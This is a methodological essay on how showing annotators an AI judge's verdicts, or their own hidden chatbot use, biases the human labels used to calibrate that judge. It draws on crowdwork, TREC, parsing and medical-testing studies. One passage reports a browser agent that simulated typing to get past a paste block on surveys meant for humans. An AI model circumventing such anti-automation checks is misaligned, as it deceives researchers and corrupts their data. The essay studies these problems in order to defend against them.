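An experiment with 410 crowdworkers shows how much seeing an AI's suggestions can damage human labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked the workers to tag excerpts from recorded conversations with themes from a fixed list. The main material was 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible themes. Five workers tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw the themes GPT-4 suggested, as a plain list, as a list that named AI as its source, or as highlighted options on the form.

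The researchers then graded GPT-4's tags against the workers' tags. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the themes that the humans chose and adds few others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions as a plain list. GPT-4's tags were the same in both cases, so the entire gain came from the change in the workers' tags. The researchers tested Llama 3.1, an open model, in the same way with its own suggestions, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

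Common safeguards did little to stop GPT-4's suggestions from influencing annotators. Majorities of unaided workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, while majorities of workers who had seen the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, even when they knew that the suggestions came from an AI. Hiring five workers per excerpt didn't help either, because all five had seen the same list. All five agreed on 8% of the suggested themes when unaided and on 38% when the form highlighted them. A team that treats high agreement among annotators as a sign of quality would therefore have preferred the labels influenced by GPT-4.

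The effect also varied by theme. GPT-4's score on the theme about the future after the pandemic was 0.81 with or without assistance, while its score on "health education and support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Low scores have more room to rise, but the same pattern could appear if annotators followed suggestions mostly where they would otherwise have disagreed with them. The findings also changed. Unaided workers identified 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while workers with GPT-4's list identified 19.

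Themes in a conversation are a matter of interpretation, so nobody can say which set of tags was right. A second TREC study, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), covers a more factual question. NIST assessors judged whether a cited web passage fully, partly or not at all supported an AI-written sentence. On 22 topics, they worked without seeing GPT-4o's label, and their label matched it in 56% of 6,742 cases. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's label first, and theirs matched it in 72% of 4,165 cases.

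A short calculation gives the share of copied labels, q, that would explain the difference. Copied labels always match, and the rest would match 56% of the time as before:

q + (1 − q) × 0.56 = 0.72, so q = 0.16/0.44 ≈ 0.36

About 36% of the labels would then be copies. This estimate assumes the two sets of topics were equally hard, which nobody can check because no topic went through both procedures. It also assumes assessors copied at random, but the published counts suggest they did not.

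If full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, GPT-4o's average exceeds the assessors' by 11.0 percentage points on the topics they labelled from scratch. By the copying rule, random copying of 36% should reduce this gap to 7.0 points, but it is 8.6 on the topics where assessors saw GPT-4o's label. The assessors seem to have deferred to GPT-4o on small disagreements but not on large ones. GPT-4o's label was full support and the assessor's was no support in 5.9% of cases labelled from scratch and 6.3% of those labelled with GPT-4o's label in view. If the topics are comparable, seeing the label hid about a fifth of GPT-4o's measured leniency, less than the rise in matching labels suggests.

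Exposure may do even less harm when a team only wants to rank many systems. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked search systems by the judge's grades and by the assessors' grades, then compared the two rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when they are identical. For single topics, the correlation averaged 0.55 when assessors worked from scratch, 0.62 when the judge had filtered the passages and 0.72 when assessors saw its grades. When they averaged each system's score over about 30 topics, the correlations were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.87. The averaged rankings already agreed so closely without exposure that it had little room to increase the agreement. The three conditions also used different topics, which the assessors chose themselves, and a rank correlation cannot be used to detect a bias that raises every system's score equally.

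### Suggestions from a different model

Showing annotators suggestions from a model other than the judge may not keep their labels independent of the judge. In the crowdworker experiment, GPT-4's tags and Llama's agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.62, better than either agreed with the unaided workers' tags. Workers who followed one model's suggestions would therefore probably have moved closer to the other's tags too.

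*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) measured this drift directly. The study used 360 sentences from essays by learners of English and two parsers, Turbo and RBG, which are programs that mark the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each sentence, one trained student marked the structure from scratch and another corrected that work. A third student corrected Turbo's output and a fourth corrected RBG's. This produced three reference sets, all from the same small team, and the researchers scored both parsers against each set. Each score is the percentage of words for which a parser found both the right link to another word and the right name for the relation.

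| Reference made by correcting | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| A student's work | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers score equally well on the first reference, the human one, but each beats the other by 3 to 4 points on the reference that started from its own output. Each parser also scores higher on both of these references than on the human one, by an average of 6.3 points when the reference was built on its own output and 2.5 points when it was built on the other parser's. Taking the suggestions from a different tool therefore removed about 60% of the inflation.

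The students had two months of training and long experience of the task, and they did not know whether a person or a parser had produced each structure. The form also required them to approve or correct every word, so they could not skip one by accident. None of this removed the bias. With modern AI judges, more than 40% of the bias may remain, given how often the nine judges discussed earlier were wrong on the same items.

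### References made by editing a draft

Sometimes annotators write a reference text, such as a translation or a model answer, and software scores each system by how similar its output is to that text. Editing a machine's draft takes less work than writing from scratch, but the edited text keeps much of the draft's wording. Systems that write like the one that produced the draft then score well regardless of their quality, which is a differential error.

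Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, found this pattern in English-to-Hindi translations at Amazon, where editors had corrected the output of an older translation system. The researchers counted the edits separating each corrected text from the older system's version and from a newer model's. Of 24,220 segments, 55% of the corrected texts were closer to the older system's version and 24% to the newer model's. The researchers had no translations written from scratch for comparison, so the older system might simply have resembled human translators more. However, they also report that the newer model was better on most aspects of quality.

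They then trained the newer model with their own method, also called StalePO. The share of segments that passed seven quality checks rose by 14.9 percentage points according to an AI judge that did not use the edited texts, and by 13.8 points according to professional translators on a subset. But the improved model scored worse than before against the edited references on all four standard similarity measures, and came last among eight models on three of them. A model trained to imitate the edited texts had the highest score on BLEU, the best-known of these measures, at 45.8 against 36.4, but it had improved by only 1.8 points according to the AI judge.

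Anchoring explains only part of the reversal. The references were also partly out of date, because the company has since changed its style guide to use everyday words in some places where the editors had used formal ones. A team can avoid both problems by having people write the reference texts for its test items without a draft, even if they edit drafts for everything else.

### When annotators know which system they are grading

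Medical research offers more evidence than AI evaluation on the effect of hiding the experimental arm from assessors. In 2012 Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled 21 randomised trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient had improved. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's odds ratio by 36% on average. The two groups agreed about most patients, and the bias came from a few judgements that differed in the same direction. High agreement between annotators who see the judge's verdict and those who do not is therefore not enough to conclude that seeing it did no harm.

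MetaBLIND, a larger study published in 2020, did not confirm the effect. It compared trials with blinded assessors to trials of similar treatments with unblinded assessors. Across 46 meta-analyses of outcomes that call for judgement, the unblinded trials exaggerated the odds ratio by an estimated 14%, with an uncertainty range from a 34% exaggeration to a 13% understatement. This range is compatible both with no effect and with one almost as large as the earlier estimate.

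Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones can hide a real effect of blinding or create a false one, because the trials also differ in size, care and funding. Comparing blind and informed assessors of the same patients avoids this problem, but researchers probably hire both kinds when they already expect bias. The second design is closer to a chatbot comparison, where blind and informed annotators can grade the same answers. A team comparing chatbots can run this test itself on a few hundred answers. Neither medical study shows how a judge's verdict affects annotators, because a verdict gives them a conclusion about each item, whereas a treatment's name only gives assessors a result to hope for.

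### Where blinding breaks down

A team cannot hide the answer annotators are supposed to grade. This matters most when the same model writes the answers and judges them. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty and the same model then marks the answer right, an annotator who reads the answer has in effect read the verdict too. Strictly, this is a shared cue because it is part of the item, but it works like exposure to the verdict. For questions with a definite answer, the annotator can look up the year before she opens the chatbot's reply. The business-school annotators did something similar when they wrote their checklists before seeing the AI's answer. Preparing first takes longer, and it works less well for open questions, where a good answer may be one nobody thought of beforehand.

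Annotators may recognise a system by its style even when its name is removed, because chatbots differ in their headings, length and favourite phrases. The design of an experiment can also reveal the source. In the shuffled set of Davide and Collovà, the labels included "unchanged" and "degraded", which required graders to compare each answer with the model's original one. The intervention had altered 22 of its 25 answers and the control only 7. The name of the arm was withheld, but a grader who assigned every altered answer to the intervention and every unaltered one to the control would have been right 40 times out of 50. Nothing suggests that the two graders did this. To measure the problem, a team can ask annotators to guess the source of each answer after they finish. Rewriting all answers in one format would hide some of the clues, although the person or model that rewrites them may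 also fix or introduce errors.

Some information that reveals the system is also needed for a correct label. For instance, citations in chatbot answers show which search engine each system uses, but if a team removes them, annotators have to judge from memory whether a source supports a sentence. Some annotators may rely on memory even when they have the source. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors occasionally marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage contained no support for it, and suspect that they relied on what they already knew about the topic. Coders may also need to know who wrote a message, because a word can be an insult from an outsider and a joke among friends. Without that information, they may mislabel messages, and will do so more often for some groups than for others.

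What annotators should see depends on how the study defines the truth. If the study asks whether a cited source supports a sentence, annotators need the text of the source, but not the name of the search engine that found it. If it asks whether a message would offend its recipient, they need to know the relationship between the two people. When necessary information could also bias annotators, they can label the item without that information, lock the label, and then label the item again with the information. Comparing the two labels shows how much the information changed the judgment, but not how much of that change was bias.

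### Whether assisted labels are better

One objection to blinding is that suggestions may improve the labels, in which case a judge would score higher against assisted labels because they are closer to the truth. Some evidence supports this. Berzak and colleagues recount that the builders of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, reported in 1993 that annotators labeled word classes more accurately when they corrected a program's output than when they started from scratch. Correcting the output also raised agreement between annotators from 92.8% to 96.5%, although part of that rise may be anchoring. The assessors whom Thakur and colleagues studied sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage, which a suggestion might have helped them notice. Another assessor, who reread a sample of the disputed cases, agreed with GPT-4o more often than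 with the original assessors. The crowdworkers who saw suggestions failed comprehension checks no more often than the others, so they were evidently still reading.

Berzak and colleagues found the opposite on quality. For each sentence, a fifth student ranked the versions where they differed, without knowing their origin, and preferred the human-made one 57% to 64% of the time. But two people had worked on that version, while only one had corrected each parser's output. The Treebank builders had instead compared annotators who each worked alone. Both results can be true, and a second annotator may improve quality more than a parser's suggestions do.

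The human version had almost no advantage where the two parsers had made the same choice. Berzak and colleagues therefore propose that annotators review the labels on which several tools agree and do the rest from scratch. That may be sensible for training data, but it suits a calibration sample badly. In 243 cases, the parsers agreed on a word's class and the human version differed. The fifth student preferred the human label in 52% of them. If those preferences were right, reviewers had approved about 126 mistakes that both parsers made, and a reference is supposed to reveal such mistakes.

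Showing annotators the judge's verdicts can make their labels more accurate but less independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with independent errors, only the annotators are wrong on 81, only the judge is wrong on 171, and both are wrong on 19. Suppose the annotators now see the judge's verdicts. They correct two thirds of the 81 mistakes that only they made, which leaves 27, but adopt a fifth of the 171 that only the judge made, which adds 34. They now make 80 mistakes instead of 100, but share 53 of them with the judge instead of 19.

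| Of 1,000 answers | Unaided | With the verdict in view |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' errors | 100 | 80 |
| Errors shared with the judge | 19 | 53 |
| Judge's apparent errors | 252 | 164 |
| Judge's true errors | 190 | 190 |

The assisted labels give an estimated error rate of 16.4% for the judge, which is closer to the true 19.0% than the 25.2% from the unaided labels. If a team knows how often its annotators err, it can correct the unaided estimate, but to correct the assisted one it must also know how many of the judge's mistakes the annotators adopted.

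The gain in accuracy depended on how well the annotators recognized the judge's mistakes. If they had adopted a third of those mistakes instead of a fifth, their labels would have been slightly worse than before. When a judge is more accurate than the annotators, even blind copying would improve the labels, so a team that only wants good labels should show annotators the judge's verdicts. However, copied labels are useless for measuring the judge.

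### Time saved and lost

Showing annotators suggestions may not save time on interpretive work, though that is usually why teams do it. Schroeder and colleagues had expected crowdworkers to go faster with suggestions. Unaided workers took 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with GPT-4's suggestions took 66 seconds if the form highlighted them and 78 or 79 if it listed them. Workers with Llama's list took 91 seconds. The assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which accounts for some of the difference. The rest may be time spent reading and weighing them. In a second set of conversations, from Boston, the average rose from 72 seconds without suggestions to 84 with them.

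For mechanical work, though, showing annotators a machine's output can save time. On the Treebank project, correcting a program's word classes was much faster than assigning them from scratch, and by 2016 such programs were accurate enough that annotators had to change only about one word in twenty, even in learners' essays. The judge's filtering at TREC also spared assessors about 40% of the passages, but they never checked the ones it discarded.

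Blinding therefore adds little work when annotators have to read and weigh a whole answer anyway, but it adds more when they would otherwise mostly confirm routine labels. Staged unblinding adds the most work, since the business-school annotators each wrote a checklist of about 11 criteria before they graded anything. A team with routine labels can still use suggestions for most of them and keep only the calibration sample blind, provided it draws the sample at random before anyone sees the judge's output.

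## Annotators who use AI tools unseen

An annotator who cannot see the judge's verdict may still paste an answer into her own chatbot, for example because she doubts the year it gives for a treaty, and label the answer based on the chatbot's reply. To the team, her label looks like an unaided human judgement. If her chatbot runs on the same model as the judge, she has probably copied the verdict the team was hiding from her.

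### Why a different chatbot gives little protection

Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes, so an annotator's chatbot can share the judge's errors even if another company built it. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. A more accurate chatbot therefore makes fewer mistakes, but each one is more likely to match the judge's.

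Asking several chatbots doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions had a correct answer from at least one model.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because their wrong answers counted as correct when they matched its own. An annotator who checks one of these shared wrong answers with a third model may well get the same false confirmation.

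These agreement rates cover only questions that both models got wrong, and don't measure how often that happens. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events that had already been decided, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This probably overstates how much their errors overlap. Spiro measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so two models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

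The leniency of the annotators' tool affects a chatbot's corrected accuracy more than the tool's resemblance to the judge does. The copying rule still holds, with the tool's acceptance rate in place of the judge's. A tool as lenient as the judge therefore distorts the corrected accuracy as much as the judge would, even if the two err on different answers. How much their errors overlap matters when the team wants to know the judge's own error rates.

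### What the prevalence figures measure

Published estimates of AI use among online workers range from under 1% to over 80%, partly because they count different things. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) distinguish people who get a chatbot's help with some answers from *agents*, programs that complete a survey on their own. They divide agents into those that a person sends to a single survey and those that maintain accounts on a survey platform without human involvement. In a calibration sample, people who get help are harder to detect than agents because they have real accounts, pass identity checks and click the labels themselves.

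The first estimates of annotators' unseen AI use are now mainly of historical interest. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 168 people on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, to summarise medical abstracts (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). A program trained to tell older human summaries from AI-written ones classified about a third of the new summaries as AI-written. The researchers chose a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the rate doesn't apply to lighter work.

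*AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports a similar figure for a different quantity, the share of people who have ever used AI help. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third said they had used AI for open-ended survey questions, but fewer than 10% did so very often. The share of answers written with AI help must be smaller than the share of people who have ever used it.

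Two studies from the summer of 2025 looked at behaviour during the task. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* checked the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants for pasted text or answers with too few keystrokes for their length. About 9% had submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter them. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy. They found that 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, pasted in outside text in suspicious ways or admitted using AI. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

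According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's own 2026 study of AI agents found likely automated text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, and in about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. A revised version of the study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, puts the rate at 11–16% for Mechanical Turk and at or below 1% for every other platform. The flagged responses were of poor quality and looked more like the work of old-fashioned scripted bots than of modern AI.

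Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who showed in 2025 that an AI agent could complete surveys undetected, declined an invitation to work on Prolific's study. He objects that the company has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders can't verify it, because Prolific has not released its detector to other researchers. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people, but the trial covered only five AI systems, which the company's own researchers had set up. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher rates from other tests. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed those tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

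Even if Prolific's figure is right, we can learn little from it about annotators who get help from AI, because the detector counts them as human. The same study found signs that people were using AI on open-ended and difficult questions. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 58 of them to evaluate the output of AI models. Of the 100, 44 had seen responses they took to be AI-written, and the share was higher among the more experienced researchers.

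How well a correction works depends heavily on which of these rates applies. In the earlier example, the judge favours one chatbot by 9 points. If the annotators' tools fully shared this bias, the chatbot would keep a false advantage of 0.8 points after correction if the tools supplied 9% of the labels, and 7.6 points if they supplied 84%.

### Typed answers and clicked labels

Nearly all of this evidence concerns typed text, but annotators usually give reference labels by clicking. Rates of AI use could be lower for clicked labels, since clicking "right" takes less effort than asking a chatbot. They could also be higher for difficult factual questions, where an honest annotator would have to spend several minutes looking something up. Copying does the most harm on these questions, so even a low overall rate of AI use could matter.

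Xu and Malkin have some indirect evidence on whether participants used AI for multiple-choice answers. One multiple-choice question in their survey tested whether participants had understood a paragraph. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, against 91% of the other participants. Many of the suspected users had apparently used AI for the typed answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. The researchers could not tell whether any particular multiple-choice answer came from a chatbot.

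A randomised trial registered in April 2026 should produce more direct evidence. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026), in *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, planned to recruit about 3,000 Prolific participants for tasks including data labelling. They vary the pay, the bonus, the technical barriers to AI use and the penalties for it. The trial was due to run until the end of December 2026.

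Until such results exist, a team can't assume that the detection methods for typed text will work on its labels. An annotator who photographs the screen with her phone and then clicks "wrong" doesn't paste or type anything. Switching browser tabs may still leave a trace, but it is a weak signal even for typed surveys, where Xu and Malkin found that it missed many suspected AI users and flagged many other people. It is weaker still for factual labels, because a careful annotator has to leave the form to look things up. Even a web search may now show her an AI-written answer above the results. A team can reduce this problem by supplying the reference works itself and asking annotators which passage settles the question.

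### What countermeasures achieve

The easiest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. In a second experiment in 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the summarising task. Some people received no request, some were asked indirectly to use their own words, and some were told directly not to use AI and warned about monitoring. To prevent copying, the researchers also showed some people the abstract as an image and blocked copying and pasting for others. The table gives the estimated share of AI-written summaries, with a margin of error of roughly 4 to 7 points for each figure.

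| | No barrier | Text as an image | Pasting blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either barrier removed a little over 40% of the AI use. The request alone lowered estimated use only from 27.6% to 24.0%, but it cut the share of people who said they had used AI from 15.8% to 3.0%. A team that asks its annotators not to use AI and then asks whether they did may therefore underestimate how many used it.

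Xu and Malkin tested a stronger request, in which they explained why they needed real opinions and asked participants to agree to work without AI. Suspected AI users fell from 4 of 50 to 0 of 50. The difference was not statistically significant, and even a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 6%.

Asking for answers without AI may work better on AI agents than on people. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin sent three commercial browser agents to the same surveys. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity finished only 7 of 30. Gemini refused every version of the survey. Blocking pasting stopped Perplexity completely, but Claude simulated typing and finished 18 of 30. These results depend on the developers' current rules, and someone who builds an agent to earn money from surveys would not include such rules.

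Blocking pasting had mixed results with human participants. On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of the 51 people in the version that blocked it still seemed to use AI, and about 14% sent no keystroke data, probably because they had disabled the script that recorded it. Another 29% of responses were worthless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. AI use had probably fallen from the 84% in the unrestricted version, but the figures are hard to compare because the original count relied mainly on pasting. Unlike labels copied from an AI, careless ones have errors that are independent of the judge's, which is an advantage in a calibration sample, but they also pull the annotators' acceptance rate towards one half.

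Keystroke logs detect AI use but don't prevent it, and they need careful interpretation. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, report that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That is an upper limit, since people also copy text for innocent reasons. When the team blocked pasting in the main study, only 4.7% tried it, yet several participants who had passed every check submitted identical nonsense. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* warns that homemade typing checks wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. It adds that a person can solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop bots, and then use AI for the answers.

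Screening annotators by the quality of their work can increase hidden AI use, because those who do best on test questions may be people who use a chatbot well. In the keystroke study, the suspected cheaters outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Having an AI grade the annotators may also increase AI use. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people used AI and other outside tools more when they knew that an AI, not a human, would assess their work.

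Supervised work should be safer, though the case for it rests more on common sense than on experiments. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, rates supervised and identity-checked settings as lower risk than text-heavy online tasks, and notes that nobody has independently tested the platforms' own safeguards against determined cheats. An annotator in a room with a supervisor, a locked browser and no phone can hardly consult a chatbot. In-house staff working from home can, and may do so even if they are professionals. Nine of the 155 researchers who answered the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues said that they had used AI to fill it in, although nobody had asked them not to. Supervised labels also cost more, so a team may want to reserve them for the calibration sample.

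### Judgement shaped by earlier AI use

Session controls restrict the tools an annotator can use while she works, but they can't remove the influence of AI she used earlier, which may lead her to make the same errors as the judge. She may have asked a chatbot about a treaty last month and remembered the wrong year it gave her. Or, after months of reading chatbot replies, she may have come to see tidy structure as a sign of care, and so approve a well-organised answer that contains a mistake. Making her check the year against a source would correct the false memory, but her changed standards are harder to correct because she applies them without noticing.

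The evidence that such effects last is suggestive but indirect. Rilla and colleagues cite experiments in which AI-suggested wording still affected people's tone after they had used it, and in which brief AI use reduced the variety of people's ideas and hindered their later unaided work. They also cite signs that spoken language has shifted since ChatGPT appeared. All of this concerns how people write, speak and think up ideas, so it leaves open whether AI use also changes which false statements they accept.

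Spiro came closer to testing that. He checked whether human forecasts had moved towards those of AI models on 179 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. After allowing for the general movement towards the truth, he estimated that the human forecasts had moved about 2% of the way to the AI forecasts, with a 95% interval from −3% to 7%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

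The test was also poorly suited to detecting slow changes in judgement. The second forecast was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, often only about two months after the launch. Spiro compared it with predictions from later models, which nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and were far more accurate than the models, so they had less reason to defer to AI than a tired annotator who knows less than the judge.

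Spiro's data also suggest that people and models shared biases before anyone could have learned them from a chatbot. On questions decided before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters and models tended to be most biased on the same topics (a correlation of 0.87 across five topics). This is weak evidence because there are so few topics, but it fits the idea that models absorb human biases from their training text. If so, even annotators who have never used AI will share some of the judge's errors.

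Annotators who have never used a language model are becoming hard to find. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 52% of American adults were using language models by March 2025. A team can't measure the effect of past use just by comparing users with non-users, because the two groups differ in other ways. *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) found in a panel of 12,224 US residents that men, younger adults, and people with a college education or higher income were more likely to use the models. A difference in labelling errors between users and non-users might therefore come from age or education. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to use or avoid AI for several months, then have them label items with known answers without any tools, though it would be hard to make sure the second group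 avoided AI.

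## Second looks at disputed labels

A team that doubts its annotators can hire a better reviewer, such as a specialist who checks every claim in an answer against sources. To save her time, the team may send her only the disputed answers, a method called discrepant resolution or *discrepant analysis*. This corrects many of the annotators' mistakes but makes the judge look more accurate than it is, even if everyone works blind and the reviewer is always right.

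### Why the judge gains

In the running example of 1,000 answers, the judge labels 810 correctly, so its true accuracy is 81%. If its errors are independent of the annotators', the two agree on 748 answers and disagree on 252. A perfect reviewer finds the judge right in 81 of those disputes, and the team counts the judge as right on 748 + 81 = 829 answers. The extra 19 are answers that the judge and the annotator both mislabelled in the same way, so the reviewer never saw them.

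| Of 1,000 answers | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and annotator agree | 748 | 824 |
| Both are wrong | 19 | 57 |
| Reviewer sides with the judge | 81 | 43 |
| Reviewer sides with the annotator | 171 | 133 |
| Judge's apparent accuracy | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| Judge's true accuracy | 81.0% | 81.0% |

The same sum works for any judge. With two possible labels, the judge and the annotator agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so

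apparent accuracy = share both get right + share both get wrong + share only the annotator gets wrong

The first and last terms together cover every answer that the judge gets right. Therefore

apparent accuracy = true accuracy + share both get wrong

With a perfect reviewer, the excess is never negative, and it grows as the judge shares more of the annotators' errors. When there are more than two labels, only identical mistakes add to the excess, because the label is disputed if the judge and the annotators make different mistakes.

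Blinding can't prevent this, because the judge's verdict decides which of the annotator's mistakes get a second look. Subtil and colleagues derive the covariance that results between the judge's errors and those left in the reference labels. For a perfect reviewer and errors that start out independent, their formula for the correct answers reduces to

covariance = judge's sensitivity × (1 − judge's sensitivity) × (1 − human sensitivity)

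Here that is 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.013, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.29, up from zero before the recheck.

A less accurate reviewer can raise the judge's apparent accuracy even more. The FDA points out that settling disputes by coin toss also raises apparent agreement. In the example with independent errors, coin tosses would settle half of the 252 disputes in the judge's favor, for an apparent accuracy of 87.4%. That is higher than with the perfect reviewer, because the judge was right in only 81 of the disputes. A reviewer who knew which label was the judge's and always trusted it would bring the figure to 100%. The reviewer should label each item from scratch, because hiding the source of each label is not enough if she knows that every item is disputed. When only two labels are possible, seeing one then reveals the other.

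The recheck does improve the reference labels. The annotators accept 58% of the chatbot's answers, while 60% are correct. After the recheck, the accepted share is 60.1% with independent errors and 60.3% with shared errors, because the remaining false approvals and false rejections almost cancel. Annotators accepted too many of the persuasive second chatbot's wrong answers, which gave it a false lead of 6 points. The recheck reduces that lead to 1.5 points if the chatbot's style misleads only the annotators, and to 3 points if it also misleads the judge. Discrepant analysis can therefore help a team compare chatbots, even though it can mislead a team about how good its judge is.

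### The dispute in medicine

The FDA illustrates the problem with an example of 220 people, 51 of whom have a disease. A new test is right about 212 of the 220, or 96.4%. It agrees with an older test on 211 people, but both tests are wrong about 7 of these. A perfect reference then settles the other 9 cases, 8 of them in favour of the new test. This raises the new test's apparent accuracy to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%. Its sensitivity is distorted more. The new test detects 44 of the 51 patients (86.3%), but in the revised table it appears to detect 45 out of 46 (97.8%), mainly because 6 patients whom both tests missed now count as healthy.

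The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity or specificity by rechecking only the disputed cases, even if the recheck uses a perfect reference. It tells manufacturers to report the original table and lets them show the recheck results separately.

Much of the argument was about DNA-amplification tests for chlamydia. Subtil and colleagues cite seven papers from 1997 to 2001 that criticise the method and one, by Schachter, that defends it. One of the critical papers calls the method "inappropriate and unscientific" in its title. The critics objected that the method usually overstates a test's accuracy, and that a test should not help define the truth used to score it.

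Laboratories kept using discrepant resolution. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, resolving the disputes raised a test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and the share of its positive results that counted as correct from 71.0% to 84.3%. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019), a systematic review, warns that published figures for chlamydia and gonorrhoea tests may be too high because of this practice. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) still reports a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine "after discrepant resolution".

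The best argument for the method is that the alternatives can be worse. Subtil and colleagues included it in their comparison despite the criticism, because the idea behind it is intuitive and appealing, and found that it sometimes came closest to the truth. In their main scenario, one person in ten is ill, and the new test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. The only references are two older tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and all errors are independent. Their formulas give these results:

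| How researchers define who is ill | New test's apparent sensitivity | New test's apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First older test is positive | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Both older tests are positive | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Discrepant analysis, with the second older test settling disputes | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Discrepant analysis is nearest to 0.90 in both columns, but it is the only one of the three that overstates sensitivity. Subtil and colleagues consider overstatement the more serious error in medicine, though perhaps less so in other fields. Overstating an AI judge's sensitivity could lead a team to stop buying human labels too early.

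When the new test's errors depend on those of the first older test, no single method is always the most accurate. In the running example with independent errors, raw agreement with the annotators puts the judge's accuracy at 74.8%, which is 6.2 points too low, while discrepant analysis is 1.9 points too high. With shared errors, raw agreement is 1.4 points too high and discrepant analysis is 5.7 points too high. If the reviewer is perfect, discrepant analysis is the better of the two only when the judge repeats fewer than a third of the annotators' mistakes. A team that has never checked the items on which the judge and annotators agree doesn't know whether its judge meets that condition.

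### Disputed labels in AI evaluation

The TREC study of whether cited passages support AI-written sentences included a second look of this kind. Thakur and colleagues had another person relabel 537 cases from scratch and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On topics where the first assessors had seen GPT-4o's label, the reviewer's kappa was 0.27 with GPT-4o and 0.07 with the assessors. On topics the assessors had labelled from scratch, the reviewer's kappa was 0.29 with GPT-4o and −0.03 with the assessors. From these results, Thakur and colleagues suggest that AI judges can be a reliable alternative to people for this task.

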